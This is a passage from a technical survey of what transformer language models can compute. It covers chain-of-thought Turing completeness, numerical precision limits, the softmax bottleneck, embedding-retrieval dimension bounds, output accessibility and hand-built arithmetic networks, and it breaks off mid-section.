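Finding the right digit is harder. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) does it by matching fractions. The transformer computes 1/3 at digit 3 by averaging over the tokens before it, and computes 1/3 in pass 3 by averaging over the tokens written so far. It turns each fraction f into the vector (f, 1, −f, −1), rescaled to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so digit 3 gets the highest attention score in pass 3. But digit 4 scores 0.997 in that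 pass, and in pass 300, digit 301 scores only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ less than digit 300. Float32 rounds both of those last two scores to 1. The theorem therefore assumes logarithmic precision and an idealized attention that ignores every position below the top score.

Under these assumptions, a transformer can simulate any machine with finitely many states by writing one token per input token and one more for the answer. For the five cups of the previous section, the transition table needs only ten entries, one for each combination of ball position and move. The number of layers stays the same however long the list of moves is.

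Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested whether writing out steps helps small transformers combine long lists of rearrangements of five items. Models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five items. Written steps also give a model more training data. To check whether that explained the benefit, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Only the models that could read their own steps learned the task well.

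### From two states to any program

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, adds a memory to the finite list of states. The memory is a tape of cells, and a head reads and writes one cell at a time. To add 1 to the binary number 1011, the head starts at the last cell. If the cell holds 1, the machine writes 0 and moves left, and if it holds 0, the machine writes 1 and stops. This takes three steps:

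1. Write 0, move left.
2. Write 0, move left.
3. Write 1, stop.

The tape now holds 1100. A transformer can produce this list as three tokens, without copying the tape at each step. Before the third step, it adds up the moves so far, which place the head two cells left of cell 4, at cell 2. Attention then searches for the latest token that wrote to cell 2. No token has written there, so the model uses the original digit, 0, and looks up the next token in a table in its feed-forward part.

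Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of any Turing machine with t written tokens, plus the tokens of the answer, for any t that is at most polynomial in the input length. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in a time that grows roughly with the square of the total number of tokens. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class of polynomial-time problems. (The construction also changes layer normalization slightly and lets each position attend only to earlier ones, not to itself.)

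Feng and colleagues studied steps in the form that people use on paper. Their models calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, so with the prime 11, a solution might read

2 × (3 + 5) − 4 = 2 × 8 − 4 = 5 − 4 = 1.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no model with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can evaluate all such expressions in one pass. But a model with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can write out the solution, however long the expression. Four layers are enough for systems of linear equations.

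Li and colleagues proved a similar result with a fixed number of bits per number. Their transformer simulates a circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Each input length has its own circuit and so needs its own network, whose width grows with the logarithm of the length.

A few written steps add very little. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, about an input of 1,000 tokens. Only 1,024 such texts exist, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would write, and use its answer. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that, for an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n doesn't take fixed-precision transformers beyond AC0, a class of circuits that cannot compute parity. With one step per input token, these transformers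 can compute parity and track the cups.

### Turing completeness and its assumptions

A type of machine is Turing complete if, for every function a computer program can compute, one machine of that type computes it on inputs of every length. Many papers claim that transformers are Turing complete, but under different assumptions.

In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers that calculate with exact fractions can simulate any Turing machine by writing out intermediate steps. Their position vectors contain the position i, 1/i and 1/i², so the number of digits grows without limit as the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only logarithmic precision.

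In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep the number of weights and the bits per number fixed. They treat the context window, the recent text that the model can read, as a queue that holds the Turing machine's tape. In each pass the model reads the oldest token and writes an updated copy at the end, and the oldest token drops out of the window. Moving the head left requires sending the whole tape through the queue once. If the machine uses 1,000 cells and runs for a million steps, the model may write about a billion tokens, but it never needs a window much longer than the tape. Li and Wang proved that transformers with windows proportional to s solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. Their proof uses idealized attention and position vectors whose formula changes with the length of the window.

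*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs a transformer that uses ordinary softmax attention and rounds intermediate results. Apart from small errors, the numbers inside it are always −1, 0 or 1. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer moves every value within ¼ of one of these numbers back onto it, so rounding errors don't add up. This requires the network's depth and width to grow with the logarithm of the context length. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that rounding to bfloat16 does no harm up to contexts of about 10³⁸ tokens.

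A language model that writes out intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine in two ways. In one, the model keeps everything it has written, so the context window it needs grows with the machine's running time. In the other, it periodically writes a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position, then continues from the summary alone, so the window grows only with the memory the machine uses.

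| Proof | Bits per number | Window grows with | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | No limit | Running time | Exact arithmetic |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Logarithm of the text length | Running time | Idealized attention |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | Memory used | Idealized attention, positions adapted to the window |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, no summaries | Almost fixed | Running time | Depth and width grow logarithmically |
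| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | Almost fixed | Memory used | Depth and width grow logarithmically |

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and error, going back whenever a guess led to a contradiction. Six layers were enough with summaries, but without them, models of the same size did badly when the training solutions ran to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from bfloat16 to float32 made almost no difference, so the models seem to have been limited by depth rather than numerical precision.

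A larger model that used summaries was trained only on Sudoku puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take between one and nine million tokens. A hard Sudoku needs a longer search but no more memory, so the summaries stay the same size.

### What a fixed context window takes away

In all of these proofs, something can grow with the length of the computation. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that a model in use has fixed weights, precision and window size, so its abilities on long inputs depend on the software that selects what goes into the window.

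A window of N tokens can hold only finitely many different texts. If the software makes room by replacing old text with a summary, the whole system has only finitely many states. Cui and colleagues note that such a system cannot add arbitrarily long numbers or check whether an arbitrarily long text reads the same in both directions. The software can instead keep the full text outside the model, show the model the first few tokens, delete one of them and append the model's output at the end. This system can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the input length, even with a window of two tokens. If the model can also read and write an unlimited external memory, the system is Turing complete.

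If the surrounding software can run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does, so the system's Turing completeness is not evidence of what the transformer itself can compute.

Even with an unlimited window, a model that otherwise stays fixed cannot solve every task by writing out its steps. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a model, with fixed precision, must fail at some length on tasks in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer, such as adding 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. It fails because its position codes repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Li and Wang's construction avoids this because its position vectors change with the window.

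Qiao and colleagues proved that, even with exact arithmetic, changing any one token except the last in a text of n tokens changes the output vector of an L-layer model by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound shrinks to zero as the text grows, so if the correct next token depends on a single distant token, the gap between the highest logits must eventually become arbitrarily small.

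These limits apply when inputs have no maximum length. By the same standard, a laptop isn't Turing complete, because its memory is finite. A context window of a million tokens can hold long calculations, and the limit matters when the intermediate steps for a task no longer fit.

### Questions that no number of steps can answer

Some problems remain unsolvable even with unlimited time and memory. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

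No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H's output is therefore wrong when D is given its own text.

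A language model that computes with finitely many digits is a program, and so is a model connected to a calculator or a Python interpreter. The argument therefore applies to both, regardless of the number format or the length of the chain of thought.

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable rules out only a method that correctly determines whether every program stops. Many programs obviously stop, and a model can answer "I don't know" about the others. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that the practical implications of such proofs need careful discussion. The proofs don't show how often people ask unanswerable questions.

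Other questions have a method that always works but takes too long. For example, running a program for k steps shows whether it stops within k steps. If k has 30 digits, this could take about 30 trillion years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Faster methods may exist for particular programs, but theorists have proved that no general method takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of the question. Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought solve only problems in P, so they can't solve this one in general.

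Some answers are too long for a model to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, which is several million tokens at a few tokens per move. "The Illusion of Thinking" (Apple, 2025) found that models that reason in writing failed on such puzzles beyond a certain size. The software developer Simon Willison objected that any model will run out of output tokens if the puzzle is long enough. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also blamed the experimental setup, and described the failure as an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. A model that can run code needs only a short program to print all the moves for 20 disks, but no computer could print the moves for 64 disks in a reasonable time.

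### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models cannot correctly carry out any task that needs more operations than a single pass performs. Attention on N tokens with vectors of d entries takes about N² × d operations, whatever the tokens are. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, used 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt they tested. Sikka and Sikka cite the time hierarchy theorem, in which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when given more time. They conclude that a model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the prompt length N.

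The argument is sound for a single pass and a problem that truly needs more operations than the pass performs. But several of the examples don't fit it:

- **Multiplying matrices.** The usual method for two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications. The matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million. One pass performs far more operations than the task requires.
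- **Counting strings.** Sikka and Sikka claim that a model can't say how many strings of k tokens a set of n tokens allows, because listing them takes nᵏ steps. The question asks only for the number nᵏ, and a few multiplications give it without a list.
- **Checking a route.** To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare it with about 10¹⁷ others. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, fewer than the operations in the 17-token pass above.

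Operation counts can also make a task look easier than it is. Following the cups takes only one lookup per move, but the number of layers, not the number of operations, limits a single pass on this task.

Models can keep computing after one pass by writing more tokens. Each token adds roughly N² × d operations, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't limit the total. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under certain assumptions about precision and attention, transformers that write enough intermediate steps can solve every polynomial-time task, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

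Sikka and Sikka doubted that models can escape the limit by reasoning in writing, partly because each pass still has the same low complexity. This doesn't settle the matter, since a single step of a Turing machine is far simpler than a pass, and long sequences of such steps can carry out any computation. Their stronger reason is that the token budget is much too small for many tasks. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, and writing out each one would fill thousands of million-token windows.

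Using an external program avoids much of this work. A model can write a few lines of code for the matrix product, and an ordinary computer can run them in seconds. The model still has to write the right program and copy the result correctly, but that is a much shorter task. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and mention combining models with more rigorous software. But no combination solves the halting problem, and tasks that take exponentially many steps remain impractical at large sizes.

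They also argue that an agent cannot check another agent's work, because checking is often harder than doing. Checking can be harder, for example when it requires proving that no shorter route exists. But checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving it, because going through the rows, columns and boxes takes no search.

### Whether training finds steps that extend to longer inputs

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can carry out any program described in its prompt, but notes that this doesn't mean a transformer would learn to do so.

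Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked when a model that learned from short written solutions will also write longer ones correctly. They assumed an idealized learner that finds the simplest transformer matching all examples up to some length. With standard position vectors and a fixed vocabulary, the written procedures that are guaranteed to extend to longer inputs solve only problems in TC0. For example, a model might learn to track five cups in writing on lists of the lengths it trained on, with no guarantee that the method works on longer lists.

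Two operations cause the trouble, and the imitation of a Turing machine relies on both. The model must find or copy items at arbitrary places in the text, and it must find the most recent of several entries for the same memory cell. Kraus and colleagues replaced both with easier operations:

- **Signposts.** Every input token gets its own label, such as a number, and the model repeats the label whenever it refers to that token. It can then match labels instead of working out positions.
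- **Value changes.** The model records each change to a cell with the old and new values. After the entries 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell holds 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the model only has to count.

With an unlimited supply of labels, the same idealized learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine and generalize to longer inputs. The text it writes grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the input length. Real vocabularies are finite, but Kraus and colleagues point out that because real windows are finite too, half as many labels as the window has tokens would be enough.

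A model can also write out the steps for parity without having to look up individual digits. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input. The last token is the answer. Unlike the model in the earlier table, it never has to find digit 3 in pass 3.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to 30 tokens and tested them on up to 60. The alternating format worked on parity at twice the training length, while a plainer step-by-step format failed. On rearrangements of five items, signposts kept the models accurate up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results further. Signposts also helped three open models from 2024 and early 2025, without retraining, when the prompt included examples that used them.

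Written steps remove the limit that a fixed number of layers imposes on a single pass. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic about what transformers can represent when it concludes that written steps offer only "partial relief" from limits built into the architecture. Its conclusion fits the evidence on learning better, because how far a method extends depends on the format of the steps. In the Sudoku experiment, the total text grew to about two thousand times the training length, but each segment between summaries stayed as short as in training.

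## Which probabilities and texts a model can output

A model uses the same final affine map to compute the logits for every token it writes, including the tokens in its intermediate steps. That map turns d numbers into V logits, where V is the size of the vocabulary and is much larger than d. Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, turns 2,048 numbers into 128,256 logits, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B turns 896 numbers into 151,936. So the earlier layers cannot set all the logits independently.

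### One number, three tokens

Suppose the vector has a single entry h, so d = 1, and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with weights 3, 1 and −2. The logits are then 3h, h and −2h.

| h | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | C |

B is never the single most probable token for any value of h, because its weight lies between the other two. The earlier layers can only choose h, so they cannot change this.

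The probabilities also depend on each other. Softmax turns the gap between two logits into a ratio of probabilities, so A is e^(2h) times as likely as B, and B is e^(3h) times as likely as C. For A to be four times as likely as B, h must be ln 2 (about 0.69), which makes B eight times as likely as C. So the model can output the probabilities 32/41, 8/41 and 1/41, but not 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

The fixed vector in the affine map can make B's logit the highest. For example, if it adds 1 to B's logit, B has the highest logit whenever h is between −⅓ and ½. But some models leave the fixed vector out of this last map.

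The vector that enters the last map has d entries, so the logit vector is a weighted sum of d fixed lists of V numbers, plus the fixed vector if there is one. The possible logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, rather than V. In Llama-3.2 1B, 2,048 suitably chosen logits determine the other 126,208. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves a matching limit for the probabilities. An outsider who collects more than d complete outputs can find d by counting the dimensions they span, even if the company keeps d secret. Most models also normalize the vector before the last map, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the last map stretches this sphere into an ellipse that identifies the model.

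### The softmax bottleneck

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes this limit with a table that has one row for every context (the text so far) and one column for every token. Each cell holds the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. If the rank is greater than d + 1, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

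Nobody knows the true probabilities of a natural language, so Yang and colleagues could only conjecture that the rank is high. They pointed out that "north" is often followed by "korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they thought a few hundred basic patterns could not cover all such differences. Their remedy was to compute several softmax distributions and average them. The logarithm of an average isn't a weighted sum of logarithms, so the limit on rank disappears. On Penn Treebank, a standard test, this lowered the perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model hesitates between.)

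Later evidence goes against the conjecture. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) took the observed next-token frequencies for a sample of contexts and searched for the best approximation that the output layer's rank allows. That approximation came much closer to the frequencies than even the largest trained models did, so the rank limit wasn't what kept those models from matching the frequencies more closely. It is an open question whether this remains true for much larger samples. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that the limit doesn't affect greedy decoding in theory, and studies how the narrow output layer affects training.

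### Tokens that can never win

With d = 2, each token's weights are a point in the plane. If three tokens are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth is inside it, then without a fixed vector, the fourth token's logit is always a weighted average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the fourth token's logit can't be higher than all three. David Demeter and colleagues found evidence of such tokens in small language models in 2020.

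This can be avoided even when d is small. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) uses the fact that two dimensions are enough for every token in a vocabulary of any size to have the highest logit for some input. One way is to space the tokens evenly around a circle, so that a vector pointing at a token gives it the highest logit. But with 50,304 tokens, the size of some real vocabularies, the second-highest logit is only about 8 parts in a billion lower. Float32 numbers just below 1 are about 60 parts in a billion apart, so rounding erases the difference. More dimensions leave more room between tokens.

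Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 released models. For each token, a fast search looked for a vector that gives the token the highest probability. If the search failed, a slower exact method either found such a vector or proved that none exists. Every token had such a vector in the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2. Of the 143 translation models, 13, all with d = 512, had tokens that could never have the highest probability. Most of these tokens were single characters or noise, and two were word stems. Their rarity is not very surprising, because Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens among 10,000 with random weights once d is above about 30.

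### Probabilities of exactly zero

A token that never has the highest probability can still appear if the program samples from the probabilities, because in exact arithmetic softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step.

Rounding can turn a small probability into zero. In float16 this happens to tokens whose logits are more than about 17.3 below the highest one, and in float32 more than about 104 below. Sampling can still pick a wrong token if its gap is smaller. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a text of a million tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Greedy decoding avoids this, and so does software that removes forbidden tokens before sampling.

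### The same limit in vector search

Many search systems do the same arithmetic as the output layer, with documents in place of tokens. One network turns each document into a vector of d numbers, and the query becomes another vector of the same length. The system scores each document by taking the dot product of the two vectors, as attention does with a query and a key, and returns the k documents with the highest scores.

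Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large d must be if every possible set of k documents is to be the right answer to some query. They assumed vectors of length 1 and required each document in the set to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. For n documents,

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents.

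To see why, take γ = 0.1. Two queries with different answers must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, each by at least 0.2. This is possible only if the query vectors are at least 0.2 apart, and in d dimensions there is room for at most 11ᵈ such vectors. There are 1,035 pairs among 46 documents, so they need at least three dimensions, because 11² is 121 and 11³ is 1,331. The requirement grows slowly with the number of documents and much faster with k:

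| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest vectors in common use have about 4,096 entries. If the gap between scores can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the vector entries then need unlimited precision.

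The real requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a network, until every pair of documents was the answer to some query. They needed 12 dimensions for 46 documents. Extrapolating from their measurements, which stop at 45 dimensions, suggests that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among 250 million documents.

They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions such as who likes Hawaiian pizza. Each question has two right answers, and all the answers come from the same 46 descriptions. A smaller version contains only those 46. The scores give the share of right answers that each system found:

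| System | 50,000 documents, among the top 100 | 46 documents, among the top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (one vector per document) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings (one vector per document) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings (one vector per document) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. BM25, which matches keywords, scored almost 90% lower when the descriptions used synonyms.

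Too few dimensions cannot explain the poor scores on the small test, because 12 are enough and the three single-vector models had 3,072 or 4,096. Training another such model on similar questions raised the share of correct answers found among the top 10 results to only 2.8% at most, while training it on the test questions themselves raised the share to nearly 100%. The vectors could represent the answers, but the model hadn't learned to produce suitable vectors for new questions. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that two other groups also attributed the failures on LIMIT mainly to causes other than geometry, and that such systems often do much worse than the geometry allows on realistic benchmarks too. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible quality grows only with the logarithm of the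 amount of data.

### How many texts a prompt can reach

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one text, so a model can't produce more texts than the number of prompts it can distinguish. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) uses this to derive a limit on text length. It calls a text accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that text and small changes to the prompt, within the model's numerical precision, don't alter the output. A prompt can be any list of m vectors, including vectors that match no token, so the limit is generous for prompts made of tokens.

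The argument counts prompts and texts. The numbers inside a transformer stay within a bounded range, and the model can't distinguish numbers closer together than its precision ε. If every entry of a vector lies between −r and r, there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens. Some texts are therefore out of reach once n is greater than

m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

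This threshold grows in proportion to m. Beyond it, the largest possible share of accessible texts falls exponentially, by a factor of V with each additional token.

Pythia 160M, a small open model, has d = 768, V = 50,304 and r ≈ 64. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰, the float16 gap just above 1, each entry can take about 130,000 distinguishable values, or 17 bits. The whole vector holds about 13,000 bits, and specifying a token takes 15.6 bits, so for lengths above about 835 tokens, there are more possible texts than one prompt vector can select among.

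Meyer and colleagues used a method called cramming to measure how long a text a model can be made to output. They kept the model's weights fixed, picked a target text, and adjusted between one and five prompt vectors by gradient descent until the model reproduced the target. They tried 20 targets for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, and this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Models could reproduce longer passages from books than sequences of random tokens, probably because they can predict much of a book passage without help from the prompt.

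The table compares the theoretical ceiling with the length at which half of the book passages succeeded, both counted in tokens per prompt vector.

| Model | d | V | Measured | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 50,304 | 90 | 835 | 9.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 50,304 | 111 | 1,090 | 9.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 50,304 | 261 | 2,030 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 896 | 151,936 | 71 | 1,000 | 14.1 |
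| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 151,936 | 80 | 1,620 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2,048 | 128,256 | 138 | 1,970 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 640 | 262,144 | 45 | 510 | 11.5 |

(The measured values come from the conference slides of Meyer and colleagues. The slides list Llama and Gemma the other way round, but only the order above fits the ratios and model sizes in the paper.)

The abstract says that the bound is within a factor of 10 of the measurements, but the basic bound is that close only for the Pythia models. A refined version lowers the ratios of bound to measurement to between 4.6 and 10.8. It accounts for the vectors filling only part of the available range, and for some tokens winning in a far larger part of it than others. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a single token wins in about 81% of the range. The true limit lies somewhere between the measurements and the bound, because a failed search for a prompt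 doesn't prove that none exists.

This limit on texts per prompt applies to any deterministic program, not only transformers. There are only Vᵐ prompts of m ordinary tokens, so such a program produces at most Vᵐ different texts from them.

### Copying

Meyer and colleagues also suggest that their theory explains why transformers fail to copy long strings. They fine-tuned several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was close to 100% for short strings but fell abruptly beyond a length that varied by model.

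The theorem about prompts of fixed length can't explain this, because the prompt in a copying task contains the whole string and so grows with the output, and the ceilings in the table are hundreds of tokens per prompt vector. The explanation rests on a second theorem, which shows that only finitely many texts are accessible even if the prompt may be arbitrarily long. This theorem assumes that sufficiently small changes in the overall mix of vectors in the prompt don't affect the model. But attention that concentrates on a single token can make the model sensitive to such changes, and copying needs this kind of attention. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem's threshold for Pythia 160M has more than 3,900 digits. This is only an upper bound, so the true limit may be far lower, but failures soon after 50 tokens look more like training that did not carry over to longer inputs.

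In exact arithmetic, sampling can produce any text, even an inaccessible one, though usually with a tiny probability, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. If greedy decoding can't produce a text, no sampling method produces it with a probability above one half, because each of its tokens would need a probability above one half and would therefore be the greedy choice.

Most inaccessible texts are useless. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰² texts of 1,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, and nearly all are gibberish. Someone may still need an exact copy of a long random string, such as a data file, but a model that can run commands needs only a few tokens to have the computer copy the file.

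*Compact transformers can't learn all sequences*, a set of notes on a 2025 paper, explains a related theorem about endless texts. It applies to transformers whose input and position vectors stay within a bounded region. If such a model learns to continue an endless row of 0s, always giving 0 a clearly higher probability than any other token, then there is some small fraction δ such that the model can't also learn any sequence with infinitely many 1s at less than a fraction δ of its positions. A row of 0s and a sequence with so few 1s are such similar contexts that the model must give nearly the same next-token probabilities after both.

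### Probabilities of whole texts

The probability a language model assigns to a complete text is also the product of the probabilities of its tokens and of stopping at the end. Most theorems about transformers concern networks that read a finished text and answer yes or no. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) examines which of those results also hold for networks that write a text token by token.

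Suppose a model flips a fair coin before each token, writing "a" on heads and stopping on tails. It gives a text of n a's the probability (½)ⁿ⁺¹, which is different for every n. Yang and colleagues studied transformers without position vectors whose attention puts all its weight on one position. Such a network can be in only finitely many internal states. It can generate text by the coin rule, since it needs the same two probabilities at every step. But if it reads a finished text and outputs the whole text's probability as a single number, it can't be right for every n, because it can output only finitely many different numbers.

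Writing a text that fits a pattern can also be easier than deciding, yes or no, whether a finished text fits it. Li and Cotterell's fixed-precision transformers can't check whether a text consists of repetitions of "ab", such as "ababab", because they can't detect whether one token directly follows another. But they can write such texts using only the latest token, since "a" is always followed by "b", and "b" by either "a" or the end. They can't write repetitions of "aab", because what follows an "a" depends on whether the token before it was also an "a".

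Yang and colleagues explain an earlier finding about texts made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. Transformers with k layers can judge whether a text has the required pattern of k blocks, but not of k + 1 blocks. When these Transformers only have to predict which tokens may come next, they can handle k + 2 blocks.

A network with finitely many internal states also can't match some probabilities exactly. Suppose a writer secretly picks one of two coins with equal chance, then flips it repeatedly to decide whether to write another "a" or stop. One coin continues with probability ½ and the other with probability ⅓. The probability of another "a" is 0.417 at the start, 0.433 after one "a" and 0.449 after two, because a longer text makes the first coin more likely. It keeps rising towards ½ without repeating a value, so the network would need infinitely many states to match it. A finite-state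 machine that makes hidden random choices can match it exactly. Both kinds of machine can produce the same sets of texts if we ignore how probable each text is.

These results don't cover transformers that use position vectors or write intermediate steps. Yang and colleagues pose the open problem of which distributions a transformer can compute if it is allowed to write such steps first, and whether these include the distributions of Turing machines that flip coins.

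## Networks built by hand to do exact arithmetic

Many of the proofs in the earlier sections only outline their networks. Once someone writes down a network's weights, anyone can run it, and its author, who knows which algorithm it follows, can argue that it is correct for every input. Long addition is the usual example. A fixed number of layers is enough in principle, since TC0 circuits can add, but the carry is difficult. In 2,748 + 6,252, the carry from the units changes every other digit of the answer, so the answer's first digit depends on the last digits of both numbers.

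### Carrying by powers of ten

In 2,748 + 6,251, the pairs of digits add up to 8, 9, 9 and 9. To check whether a carry enters the thousands place, a network can divide the hundreds sum by 10, the tens sum by 100 and the units sum by 1,000, then add the results. There is a carry if the total reaches 1. The total is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, so there is no carry and the answer is 8,999. In 2,748 + 6,252, the units add up to 10, so the total is exactly 1, there is a carry, and the answer is 9,000.

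Attention produces such weights easily. If the score drops by ln 10 (about 2.3) with each place of distance, softmax shrinks the weight tenfold each time. A ReLU step can then compare the total with 1.

That step has to distinguish 0.999 from 1. Just below 1, bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart, so 0.999 rounds to 1. The network then carries into the thousands and writes 9,999 instead of 8,999. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because both totals are now 1. Formats with more digits of precision fail in the same way on slightly longer numbers. The table applies to a network that forms the exact total and rounds it once.

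| Format | Spacing just below 1 | Last total that stays below 1 | First total that becomes 1 | Lower digits at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.99 → 0.98828 | 0.999 | 3 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 0.999 → 0.99902 | 0.9999 | 4 |
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.9999999 → 0.99999988 | 0.99999999 | 8 |

Using whole numbers instead of fractions does not prevent rounding in these formats. Bfloat16 rounds 999 to 1,000, float16 rounds 9,999 to 10,000, and float32 rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. Each extra decimal digit requires about 3.3 more bits of precision, so this method needs more precise formats for longer numbers.

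The errors are also easy to miss. Among the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, exactly 1,000 add up to 999, so bfloat16 gets the next digit wrong for one pair in a thousand. In float32 with eight lower digits, the failure affects only two random pairs in 100 million, so a test on 10,000 random sums would almost certainly show 100% accuracy.

### Carrying from the nearest place that isn't a nine

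A place whose digits add up to 8 or less never produces a carry, even if one enters it, because 8 + 1 is 9. A place with a sum of 10 or more always produces one, and a place with a sum of 9 produces one only if a carry enters it. So to decide whether a carry enters a given place, the network can find the nearest lower place whose sum isn't 9 and check whether that sum is at least 10. Chip designers use the same idea, called carry-lookahead, in adding circuits.

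Two transformer layers are enough for this if the question has the form "a+b=" and both numbers have the same number of digits:

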